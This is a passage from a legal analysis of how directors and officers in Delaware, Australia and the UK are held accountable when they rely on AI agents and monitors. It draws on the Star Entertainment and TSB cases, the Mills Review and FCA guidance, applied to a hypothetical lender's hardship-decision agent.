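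Matera holds that section 141(e) still protects directors' reliance on the officers, experts and vendors behind the software, provided that it is informed and that directors reassess it from time to time. This appears more permissive than Petrin's view, but both can be right because Petrin is writing about reliance on the software itself. The table applies their views to the lender's directors.

| What a director relies on | Does section 141(e) probably protect the director? | Reason |
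|---|---|---|
| The chief risk officer's own assessment of hardship decisions | Yes | The section lists officers as a source |
| The monitor's report, which the chief risk officer presents | Probably | The information comes through an officer, but the director still needs good faith |
| The vendor's written assessment of the monitor | Perhaps | A vendor may have expertise in software but none in hardship law |
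| The monitor's dashboard, which the director opens alone | Doubtful | Software is not an officer, employee or expert |

The last answer is debatable, because the section also protects reliance on the company's records, and a director could argue that a dashboard is one. A court might accept this for a count of refusals, which the software takes straight from a database. A court should be more cautious about a statement that none of the refusals was unlawful, because that is a legal judgment.

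If the chief risk officer merely forwards the monitor's report, the directors may be protected because they relied on an officer who added nothing to it. *AI Judgment Rules* (2024) treats reflection and review as core elements of how company law understands a board's decisions, and argues that people process the output of a black-box system very differently from traditional advice. On that reasoning, a forwarded report should give the directors little protection unless the officer can answer their questions about it.

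The chief risk officer has a weaker position than the directors because Section 141(e) protects members of the board and does not mention officers. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, separately lets officers rely on employees and outside advisers. Without such a statute, a Delaware officer would have to persuade the court that relying on the monitor was honest and reasonable.

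The statute's omission of officers makes little difference to a Caremark claim. An officer who honestly relied on the monitor has not acted in bad faith, and one who knew that it was failing could not claim good-faith reliance even if the statute covered officers. The omission matters more for claims of gross negligence, where officers have more use for a reliance defence than directors do because the charter can shield directors more fully.

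### What a court could compare the system with

To judge whether the lender made an honest effort, a court may look at what other companies do or what regulators recommend. Petrin suggests that managers could eventually breach their duty of care by failing to use AI where it is commonplace and clearly improves results, and notes that this may happen first in risk management and compliance. A lender that never used software to search its logs might then look careless, although carelessness would still not be bad faith.

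US banks have long had guidance on checking the models they use. In April 2026 three federal regulators replaced the 2011 version with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It describes three parts of validating a model:

- examining whether its design makes sense;
- comparing its outputs with what happened in reality, known as outcomes analysis; and
- monitoring whether it still performs as expected when conditions change.

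The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", meaning review by people with the expertise and independence to criticise a model and enough influence to get it changed.

However, a footnote leaves generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the lender is a bank, the guidance would apply to an old statistical scoring model but not to the agent that replaced it. It could also apply to the monitor that checks the agent's decisions, if that monitor were a conventional statistical model. The regulators add that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls over anything the guidance does not cover.

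The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that this does not exempt agents, because banks' general risk-management obligations still cover them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* emphasises how much bankers must sort out for themselves. These views are compatible, because a general obligation to control risk does not specify how many files the chief risk officer should check.

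The lender could adopt the guidance's methods voluntarily, but not all of them would transfer easily. Outcomes analysis works well for credit scoring because borrowers eventually repay or default. But it could miss an unlawful refusal of hardship relief, because the borrower might struggle on and repay in full, which would make the refusal look like a success in the lender's data. Someone who understands the rules has to decide the case again to find the mistake.

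In April the OCC promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its notice of the new guidance, to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In November it issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, the document it had prepared with AI's help. The framework is about AI in general, which a recent executive order relabelled "super intelligence". The OCC intends it mainly for generative and agentic systems and includes credit decisions in its scope. The OCC suggests that controls could depend more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication. A simple agent with authority to start transactions might need closer control than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

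According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. The lender has a similar problem, because an agent that decides 499 of 500 requests lawfully looks excellent on average. The framework also contemplates named executives accountable for AI and human monitors with the authority and practical ability to intervene.

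Neither document sets a binding standard. The three regulators wrote that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, although they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. These documents may not apply if the lender is not a bank.

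A claimant could still use such guidance as evidence of what an officer knew. Suppose the compliance team sent the chief risk officer the passage about rare but harmful events, and the officer kept using a monitor that reported only averages. The officer could hardly deny knowing about the risk. But departing from voluntary guidance falls well short of bad faith, especially if the officer had a reason.

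The lender's own targets may be more useful to a claimant. SR 26-2 refers to performance thresholds that a bank sets for itself. If the lender's policy requires an investigation whenever the monitor misses more than 20 of 100 planted files, the chief risk officer has accepted in advance that 30 misses is a warning. Ignoring it would look much more like a knowing failure than ignoring a statistic with no agreed meaning. An officer worried mainly about being sued would therefore have a reason to set a loose threshold or none at all.

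## Reasonable care in Australia and the Star Entertainment judgment

In Delaware, an officer who sets a loose threshold for investigating the monitor's misses, and honestly thinks it good enough, has probably not acted in bad faith. An Australian court could treat the same threshold as a breach of duty, because section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use reasonable care and diligence. The court compares the officer's conduct with that of a reasonable person who had the same office and responsibilities in a company in the same circumstances. An officer can breach this duty without knowing they were neglecting the job.

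If the lender were Australian, the chief risk officer's honest belief that 40 checks a day were enough would not settle the matter. The court would ask whether a reasonable person in that post would have worked out how little 40 checks can detect, which is a simple calculation. Not every missed refusal would be a breach, however. According to the Federal Court's summary of the main recent case, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* (2026), a court weighs the potential benefits of a course of action against its reasonably foreseeable risks. Checking all 4,000 decisions would cost the lender much of what the agent saves, so a reasonable officer might well check only 150.

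The route to court is also shorter, because the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, can sue an officer directly without first persuading the board. It can ask for a financial penalty and a ban on managing companies. Section 180 covers officers in every industry, unlike the UK's similar test of reasonable steps, which covers senior managers in finance.

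### What happened at Star

In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 current and former directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a listed company with casinos in New South Wales and Queensland. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026) calls the case the first to accuse a board of breaching its duty of care in overseeing non-financial risk. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial, and Justice Michael Lee decided the claims against the other nine in March 2026. Lee (2026) reviews what each executive knew in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*.

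Half of the case concerned junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino and often lend them money. Star's largest junket was Suncity, which had its own gaming room, Salon 95. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), Star's turnover from Suncity grew from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019. Michael West Media's *Ex-Star boss in breach over ‘dysfunctional’ culture* (2026) reports that money arrived at the room's service desk in blue cooler bags and that junket staff hid from the security cameras under blankets.

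Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had read an email with alarming information about Suncity by mid-May 2018. In July he received a report from the accounting firm KPMG, which had found that Star did not ask where junket operators and their funders got their money. When the board met on 26 July, its only written information about Suncity and Salon 95 was a reference in Bekier's May report. By August 2019 Bekier also knew about police exclusions connected with Suncity and press allegations about its dealings with Crown, a rival casino company. He replied "Why not?" when a newspaper asked why Star still used Suncity.

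Paula Martin was Star's general counsel and company secretary, and later its chief legal and risk officer. She knew about the email and the KPMG findings, had visited Salon 95, and had further information about Suncity from other sources. She did not make sure the board heard about it either.

The rest of the case concerned National Australia Bank (NAB), Star's main bank. ASIC says that Star's customers used China UnionPay cards to obtain more than A$900 million from NAB machines at the casinos between 2013 and 2019. China UnionPay did not allow gambling on its cards, but gambling was the main purpose of Star's arrangement. When NAB asked for confirmation that the cards were not funding gambling, Star replied on 7 November 2019 with an email that Lee calls "badly misleading". Lee found that Martin, who had reviewed the draft and answered that it "looks ok", knew it was false.

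In March 2020 Bekier received a warning letter stating that the card transactions had no gambling component. He accepted at trial that he knew this was untrue. He never asked to see what Star had been telling the bank.

### Why the two executives lost

ASIC proved four of its seven claims against Bekier and all three against Martin, according to Hanrahan's *ASIC and The Star* (2026). It failed to prove, for example, that Bekier had breached his duty by approving more credit for two junkets. Lee later merged two of Bekier's four breaches because they overlapped.

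Most of the proven breaches were failures to pass information upward. A reasonable chief executive would have told the board about the email by the July 2018 meeting and recommended suspending business with Suncity until someone had satisfied the board of its probity. Martin also had to make sure that Bekier and the board knew what she knew, but Lee rejected the argument that she had to get the relationship suspended or ended, because that was outside her role. The two officers therefore had to respond differently to the same facts. But Lee refused to let Martin narrow her duty by dividing her responsibilities between her several posts, as if knowledge gained in one did not count in another.

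The bank claim against Bekier is the most useful for thinking about AI. He breached his duty by failing to ask for the correspondence after he had read a letter he knew to be wrong. ASIC did not allege that he knew the terms of the November email. An officer can therefore breach section 180 without knowing the main fact, if what they do know should have made them ask.

According to the court's summary, however, an officer's failure to take a step is irrelevant if a reasonable person would have taken it only with information the officer did not have. Bekier could be at fault for not asking about the email, but he could hardly then be at fault for not correcting an email he had never seen. *High stakes governance*, by the law firm HopgoodGanim, states the rule a little more broadly. It bases the test on the information "reasonably available" to directors at the time, which might include what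 they would have learned by asking a simple question. ASIC would want to rely on the broader version in a case about an agent's logs.

### Penalties and appeals

| Executive | Subject of the breaches | Penalty | Ban on managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Suncity and the bank | A$700,000 | Six years |
| Paula Martin, general counsel and later chief legal and risk officer | Suncity and the bank | A$400,000 | Seven years |
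| Gregory Hawkins, head of the Sydney casino | Suncity | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | The bank | A$60,000 | Nine months |

Hawkins and Theodore agreed their penalties with ASIC, and another judge approved them in 2025. Lee set Bekier's and Martin's penalties on 17 June 2026. ASIC had asked for A$1.3 million from Bekier and A$1.1 million from Martin, and the maximum for each was A$2.3 million. Lee thought the earlier settlements were generous and would have imposed larger penalties without them, but any difference between the colleagues' penalties had to be rational. Martin's ban is longer than Bekier's because she did not oppose the seven years ASIC requested. The two must also pay 45% of ASIC's costs.

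Lee accepted that the breaches "sounded in negligence", that neither executive had enriched themselves, and that the affair had effectively destroyed Bekier's career as a senior public company executive. Negligence would not support an oversight claim in Delaware.

Both executives appealed on 14 July 2026, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). The appeals appear to be undecided, so the findings against them may still change. ASIC has said it will not appeal the decision on the seven directors.

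### Why the seven directors won

The non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not manage the company, relied on Bekier and Martin to tell them about serious problems. Australian law generally allows this. Under the liability judgment, as Bell quotes it, directors may rely on managers "without verification" unless they know of facts that make this unsafe, or would have known of them had they taken ordinary care. Directors have to ask questions once something would make a prudent director suspicious.

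Lee wrote that the evidence did not generally show these directors to be vigilant people applying an enquiring mind, and that he was not endorsing how the board had worked by dismissing the claims. He attributed the result to how ASIC had pleaded its case. A regulator that framed its claims differently might have won on similar evidence, so other boards have little reason to be reassured by the result.

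According to Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance*, the directors also argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand. The seven directors won, but Lee rejected this argument because boards control what they receive, and a director who cannot cope with the volume must get it changed. The law firm Maddocks likewise says that directors who can't understand the papers have to make management produce better ones.

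Lee had some sympathy with them. AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes his complaint that the modest bundle of board papers has become "an electronic publishing project". In his view, managers include everything partly to protect themselves from criticism, and directors respond by reading what looks central and assuming someone would have highlighted anything alarming.

### The judge's remarks on AI summaries

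Some directors now use AI to summarise long papers. Lee thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many do so informally. He did not object to this, but he wanted boards to adopt formal policies on it rather than tolerate private use that nobody discusses. The court's summary of the judgment gives his view as "the use of technology may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace human judgment".

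These remarks were not needed for the decision, because the breaches took place between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and no claim depended on an AI summary. They are therefore obiter, which means that other judges may find them persuasive but do not have to follow them. Bell endorsed them in a lecture in May 2026, which is not binding either. He added that close knowledge of how a company uses AI might arguably now be part of the minimum care required of every director.

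Lee's treatment of long board papers suggests how a court might deal with an AI summary that omits something important. If page 212 of the board pack describes the cooler bags and a director's AI tool leaves them out of its summary, the director still received the information. Blaming the tool would be much like blaming the length of the pack. A director whose pack never mentioned the bags has a far better defence.

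### An agent in place of the executives

In a hypothetical version of the case, Star brings in an AI agent at the start of 2018 to decide which risks its leaders hear about. Guards and cashiers file incident reports as before. The agent reads these reports along with consultants' findings and letters from the police, and writes a weekly summary for the chief executive and a page for the board. It classes the cooler bags as ordinary cash deliveries and the KPMG findings as work in progress. It leaves both out of every summary, and no executive reads the originals.

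The officer who deployed the agent, perhaps the chief legal and risk officer, would be the most exposed, even if they had never heard of the cooler bags. ASIC could build its claim on what this officer knew at the launch. Money laundering is an obvious danger for a casino, and the board would now depend on software to learn of it. A reasonable person in the post would probably have tested the agent with invented reports of suspicious cash, had someone read a sample of what it filed as routine, and given the guards a way to reach a person. An officer can do all of this without knowing what is happening in Salon 95, so the rule about missing information is no defence for skipping these steps.

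Premise 3 of the four-step argument is much stronger for this officer than for one in Delaware, because this officer may be held accountable for arranging to know less. The governance website Better Boards quotes the principle that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent".

If the officer took sensible precautions and the agent still missed the bags, they have probably met the standard. Section 180(2), the business judgment rule, might also protect them. It covers an officer who decides in good faith and for a proper purpose, has no material personal interest in the matter, has become as well informed as they reasonably think appropriate, and rationally believes the decision is in the company's best interests. The officer currently has to prove all this. Bell cites an earlier ruling that someone who "simply neglected to deal with proper safeguards"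 has made no judgment for the rule to protect. The rule could therefore cover an officer who compared a sample of 50 reports with one of 200 and chose 50, but not one who never thought about sampling.

The chief executive who received the clean summaries would probably have met the standard in July 2018, as long as he had good reason to trust the system and no other warning. He could not pass on an email he had never seen. His position would be harder to defend in August 2019, when newspapers were reporting allegations about Suncity that he could read without the agent's help. A summary that still showed nothing wrong should have made him ask why. He would be in similar difficulty if the bank letter of March 2020 had reached him, since he would have recognised the false statement, as Bekier did.

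This chief executive also sits on the board, so he might invoke section 189, which presumes that a director's reliance on information from employees, officers or experts is reasonable if it is in good faith and follows an independent assessment. Bell doubts that the section guarantees protection for someone who relies on an AI system's output, and the law firm Lander & Rogers thinks an independent assessment may be impossible if nobody can explain the system's reasoning. Losing the presumption would not put the chief executive in breach, but he would have to show that his trust was reasonable, for example by pointing to what he had asked about the agent's tests.

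Section 198D lets directors delegate their powers to an employee or "any other person", and Bell points out that an AI system is not a person. Here, however, the directors delegated to the risk officer, who used an agent. Under section 190, directors are responsible for how a delegate uses their powers unless they believed, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that the delegate was reliable and competent. To avoid responsibility, they must also have made proper inquiries if the circumstances called for them. Bell leaves open whether the delegate must be competent at using AI as well as at the task itself.

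A casino board that asked who had tested the agent, and received a sensible answer, would probably have met the standard. A board that knew software was choosing its risk information and never asked about it would be at greater risk of falling short, although Lee dismissed the claims against the Star directors even while criticising their lack of curiosity. ASIC would do better to plead that the board should have asked about the agent than that it should have acted on cooler bags it did not know about.

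### Where the comparison fails

The fact that mattered most in the real case was that the executives knew. Lee ends his penalty judgment by observing that governance rarely fails because information is entirely absent. More often, "the watchman sees the sword coming and does not blow the trumpet". In the agent version, the information is in Star's files, but no senior person has seen it. ASIC could then no longer rely on most of what it proved against Bekier and Martin, and would have to show instead that someone had carelessly designed or supervised the reporting system.

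The court's reasoning about the email to the bank is even harder to apply to AI agents. If an agent had written and sent the email, perhaps nobody at Star would have known that it was false. Martin approved a statement that she knew was untrue, whereas an officer who let software answer a bank's compliance questions without reading the answers might only have been careless. Lee also considered Martin's conduct more serious because of her legal training. He set the penalties mainly to deter, and with AI agents a fine or a ban can do that only by making officers more careful about deploying them.

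Lee repeatedly linked his expectations to Star's casino licence, which gives the company valuable privileges in return for vigilance. An officer of a furniture chain might therefore not need to check as much.

At the imagined casino, guards and cashiers still see the cooler bags, and one of them might tell a manager or the police about them regardless of what the agent does with the report. The lender has replaced most of its caseworkers with an agent, which counts against its chief risk officer because a reasonable officer there would need stronger safeguards than the casino's.

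## Reasonable steps by senior managers in UK finance

If the lender were a UK bank, it would have to decide in advance which executive was responsible for hardship decisions, and tell its regulators. In the Star case, ASIC had to work out years later what each officer should have done. The UK requirement comes from the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Some reformers want named responsibility in other industries too. The regime followed a parliamentary commission's finding in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. A chief risk officer who says that nobody saw the agent's refusals would also be claiming ignorance.

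### What a regulator has to prove

Two regulators apply the regime to banks. The FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks and insurers. A firm assigns each key function to a named senior manager, whom the regulators must approve. A statement of responsibilities records what that person answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, a regulator can act against the manager personally. Penalties range from public censure to a fine or a ban from the industry.

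The firm's breach is not enough by itself. Under sections 66A and 66B of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to establish four things:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm.
2. The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
3. At the time, the person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid the breach occurring or continuing.

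The regulator must prove all four elements. In 2013 Parliament legislated to reverse the burden on the fourth, so that a senior manager would have been liable unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps, but it abandoned this rule in 2016. Under that rule, a chief risk officer who could not explain the agent's refusals might have lost for that reason alone. Now the regulator has to identify a step that a reasonable person would have taken and the officer did not. An officer still needs good records, because it is hard to answer the regulator's account without them. The regulator can also demand emails and the agent's logs before it decides whether to bring a case, which a Delaware shareholder usually cannot do.

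The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second way to hold senior managers accountable, under the regulators' conduct rules. These require managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulatory requirements. The rules do not mention a breach by the firm, so in principle a manager could break them before any borrower is harmed.

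Neither route requires proof that the manager knew of the breach, though a third route, for people "knowingly concerned" in a breach, does. Even where proof of knowledge isn't required, what the manager knew affects what counts as reasonable. Addleshaw Goddard points to FCA guidance that emphasises "personal culpability", meaning that the conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard. As in Australia, the chief risk officer's honest belief in the daily checks would also have to be reasonable.

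The third element can be difficult when several executives share an agent. The regulators told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms do not need a new senior role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations function, which normally covers technology, and on the chief risk function, but doubts that a business area's manager could escape responsibility by pointing to either. The lender's caseworkers used to report to the chief risk officer, so the officer's statement should list hardship decisions as well as risk controls. If it does, the officer could hardly claim that the agent is the technology department's responsibility.

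### The letter that TSB's chief information officer relied on

The closest precedent for trusting a vendor is TSB's move to new computer systems. The bank, which had about 5.2 million customers, was still using the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, when the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid in 2015. TSB then hired Sabadell's technology companies, known as SABIS, to design, build and run a replacement, and SABIS used outside suppliers. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had previously led.

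The move took place over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed for many customers, all 550 branches were affected, and some problems lasted for months. The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, according to the Bank of England. In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* describes this as the PRA's first action against a senior manager for breaking the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

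The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) focuses on a letter that SABIS sent on 5 April 2018, about two weeks before the move. SABIS wrote that it was confident the new platform was ready, gave early results from tests that were still under way, and referred to confirmations it had received or expected from its main suppliers. In a memo recommending that the bank go ahead, Abarca said that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied its letter could be relied on. He did not explain why, and the board never received the letter.

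The PRA found that parts of the letter expressed "good intention or expectation" rather than facts about completed work, and that the suppliers' own statements contained caveats. Its findings against Abarca come down to three questions that he should have pursued:

- What had SABIS finished, and what did it merely expect to finish?
- Had SABIS critically assessed its suppliers' confirmations before passing them on?
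- Was SABIS still capable of the job, given the problems with every batch of services that had already gone live?

Abarca had reason to ask, because he knew of the risk that TSB could not see enough of what SABIS's suppliers were doing. Eight weeks before the move, SABIS acknowledged a gap in its controls that "was proving difficult to close", according to a passage from the notice quoted by The Stack.

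The PRA did not accuse Abarca of dishonesty. It accepted that he believed throughout that TSB would not move until it was ready, and that he had played a key part in postponing the original date of November 2017. In Delaware, those facts would greatly weaken an oversight claim. The PRA still found against him because his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. That test leaves managers some latitude, since two competent officers could respond differently and both be within the range.

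The case has limits as a precedent. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The PRA also used the conduct rules, so the case is a better guide to the meaning of "reasonable steps" than to the four statutory elements.

### From SABIS to a vendor's agent

Suppose a vendor built the lender's agent on a model from a large AI developer. A week before launch, the vendor writes that it is confident the agent applies hardship law correctly, and that the developer has confirmed the model is suitable for financial services. This letter has the same weaknesses as the one from SABIS. The chief risk officer should ask what the vendor tested, what caveats the developer attached, and whether the vendor checked the developer's statement or only repeated it. If a pilot went badly, the officer should also reassess whether the vendor can do the work.

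The same applies after launch. The PRA criticised the lack of formal reassessment during a programme with a fixed end. An agent's vendor may replace the underlying model every few months, and each replacement could invalidate last year's assurance.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to testing. SABIS had a list of tests that it could complete, and a diligent officer could find out whether it had done so. An agent can pass every test on the list and still fail with borrowers nobody thought to include. Suppose the vendor reports, truthfully, that the agent decided 200 randomly chosen past files without an unlawful decision. That is a statement of fact and not of good intentions, yet if one request in 500 is of the type the agent gets wrong, there is a 67% chance that 200 files include none of them:

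0.998^200 ≈ 0.67

So the officer has to ask whether the tests could have found the fault, as well as whether the vendor completed them.

Access to an outside vendor's agent may also be harder to get than access to SABIS, which belonged to TSB's own group. Addleshaw Goddard warns that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" tool may be unrealistic. That is a fair defence for an officer accused of not understanding the model's inner workings, but a poor one for failing to test the agent, because the lender can give it invented files without seeing inside it. If the vendor won't allow such tests, the officer can decline to buy the agent.

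The cases also differ legally. Abarca failed to ensure that TSB followed the PRA's outsourcing rules. Those rules may apply differently or not at all if the lender licenses the agent as software and runs it itself, although the general conduct rule would still apply. The FCA's October guidance raises a similar concern, warning firms against depending too heavily on AI suppliers, according to *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

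### Why the Mills Review left the regime alone

The FCA published the Mills Review on 6 July 2026. Mills assesses how well the regime works for each of his five human roles. The table summarises his assessment and adds the lender's equivalent.

| Human role | Mills's assessment of the regime | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Operator or collaborator | Works effectively | A caseworker uses AI to find documents or draft a decision |
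| Consultant | Works effectively, but people may need to challenge the AI's recommendations | A caseworker reads a recommendation and decides |
| Approver | Accountability stays clear, but oversight gets harder | A caseworker approves the agent's finished decision |
| Observer | Accountability stays clear but is harder to exercise, and meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate | The agent decides 4,000 requests and staff check 40 |

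The lender has gone straight to the bottom row, where Mills expects it to be harder to show how an outcome came about, where an error started and whether a manager took reasonable steps. He treats this mostly as a problem for firms and managers, but it is also a problem for the FCA, which bears the burden of proof. If nobody can establish why the agent refused a borrower, the FCA may struggle to show that a particular step would have been a reasonable way to prevent the refusal.

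Mills gives several reasons for leaving the regime unchanged. Its principles do not depend on any technology, and its designers meant it to apply as business models changed. The firms that responded supported it and mainly wanted to know how to comply. He also thinks the problem might shrink, because future models could be less opaque and better tools for checking them could make reasonable steps easier to take.

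The point about flexibility is the strongest, because a test based on what a competent person would do can apply to an agent as easily as to a department of caseworkers. The firms' support is less persuasive, since executives may prefer a familiar, flexible test to a new, stricter one. The hope about better technology may prove right, but it does not help an officer whose agent is already deciding cases.

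Mills writes in one passage that firms and individuals "remain accountable for outcomes", even where they do not directly control how a model behaves or changes. For individuals, this goes further than the statutory test, which requires senior managers to take reasonable steps. Those who do are not liable under that test just because the outcome was bad. The firm's position is different, and the UK's digital regulators have issued a joint statement on companies that deploy agents.

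His third recommendation is that the FCA monitor the move to more autonomous systems and clarify how existing rules apply to them, including how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps. Mills wants firms to be able to show that they:

- monitor how a system behaves;
- keep testing it once it is in use;
- have controls that detect when it goes outside expected limits; and
- act on the problems they find.

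He adds that expectations should be proportionate to the system's autonomy and risk, and that the FCA should use what it learns from supervision to judge whether the rules themselves need to change. These recommendations are for the FCA's board to consider and do not bind it. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expected the regime to stay as it is, with clarification for autonomous AI to follow.

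The consultancy Jaywing points out that where AI makes the decisions, AI also generates the evidence that they were fair. The review does not say whether such evidence is enough to prove compliance with the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The lender's monitor shares the agent's blind spot, so a regulator could reasonably accept its reports as evidence only if someone had checked the monitor by other means.

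### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA was already under pressure to be more specific. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray). The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have before relying on AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, and that fear of personal liability might be slowing adoption.

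HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports an argument that holding senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand is unduly burdensome. The FCA replied that it was reasonable to expect senior managers to understand the systems. TSB's case suggests how these positions might be reconciled. The PRA faulted Abarca for accepting a letter without asking enough questions, not for failing to understand the platform's code, and an officer can question a vendor's claims without being an engineer.

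On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, with examples from supervision, discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test AI systems. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an article by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the guidance's three main subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first is relevant to the lender because people who ask for hardship relief are often ill or short of money. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement.

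Lawyers disagree about how much the publication helps. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed "little light on regulatory expectations". Latham & Watkins was more positive and advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. An example of a bank that reviews its agent's decisions well would give the chief risk officer something to copy, but it would not show whether 40 checks a day is too few or 150 is enough.

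The FCA has reasonable grounds for not setting a fixed number. How much a manager must do depends on the firm, the customers and the potential harm, and a number would encourage managers to do that much and stop. It could also go out of date with the next model. But the penalty falls on an individual, who has a stronger claim than a company to know in advance what is required. The regulator bears the burden of proof, which gives managers some protection because it is harder to prove that someone fell short of vague expectations. The FCA's examples of poor practice reduce that protection, since from 19 October a manager whose methods match one of them will have trouble arguing that those methods were reasonable.

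On 24 November the FCA added a page about agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that this holds when an outside company supplies the technology, and that existing rules already require firms to monitor customer outcomes and fix problems. Few people had disputed who is accountable, but it is still unclear how much monitoring is enough. The FCA may get closer to an answer in the "Agentic Policy Sprint" it plans to hold with firms, technology providers and policymakers.

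### The evidence the lender's officer would need

An example from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard shows why pre-launch evidence is not enough. A senior manager approves an AI tool that tested well, after being advised that it might sometimes behave unexpectedly and that nobody can eliminate this risk. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the result is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but considers the point arguable.

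At the lender, 5% would be 200 borrowers a day, and the daily checks would reveal such a common fault within days. Because the fourth statutory element also covers a breach that continues, the chief risk officer would then have to justify leaving the agent running, and even a reasonable original approval would be little help.

The lender's real fault is much rarer, at eight refusals a day, and the officer needs better evidence to show that missing it was reasonable. The following list, which no regulator has prescribed, applies the lessons of the TSB case and Mills's four points to hardship decisions.

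| Stage | Evidence | What it would help the officer show |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Statements of responsibilities that cover the agent, its limits and the vendor | Everyone knew whose job each part was |
| Before launch | The vendor's full test results, with its own caveats and the AI developer's | The officer looked behind the vendor's assurance |
| Before launch | The lender's own tests, including borrowers with several jobs or long illnesses | Someone had looked for rare faults that harm vulnerable people |
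| Before launch | A dated note of why the officer chose this number of checks, and what it could miss | The sample was a considered choice |
| While the agent runs | Results of the daily sample, and of planted errors that test the reviewers | The checks were capable of finding something |
| While the agent runs | Refusals broken down by borrowers' circumstances | The officer looked beyond the averages |
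| While the agent runs | Complaints that reach a person without passing through the agent or the monitor | A warning could get past a fault in the software |
| While the agent runs | Fresh tests after each change of model, rule or vendor | The officer did not rely on an old assurance |
| After a fault appears | A record of when the officer heard of it and what they stopped, and when | The breach did not continue longer than necessary |
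| After a fault appears | A search of the logs for everyone affected, new decisions and compensation | The lender put right more than the cases that complained |
| After a fault appears | Reports to the board and regulators, and a review of why the checks missed it | The officer passed on what they knew and fixed the checks |

One of the best tests is possible only before the caseworkers leave. The lender could run the agent for ten working days without letting it send anything, while the 40 staff decide the same requests as usual. Of the 40,000 requests, about 80 would come from borrowers on sick leave from two employers, and the agent would wrongly refuse them all. Even if the staff decided only half of those cases correctly, the comparison would produce about 40 disagreements of the same kind.

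Someone would have to find them among the other disagreements. If the agent and the staff differed on 5% of requests, there would be 2,000 files to read, or about 20 days' work for one caseworker at the old rate of 100 a day. That is little work for a lender about to stop using most of its 40 caseworkers, and a regulator could fairly ask why an officer had not had it done. The test would miss a wrong rule that the agent and all the staff had learned, but an officer who ran it and acted on the results would have a much better case than one who relied on the vendor's letter.

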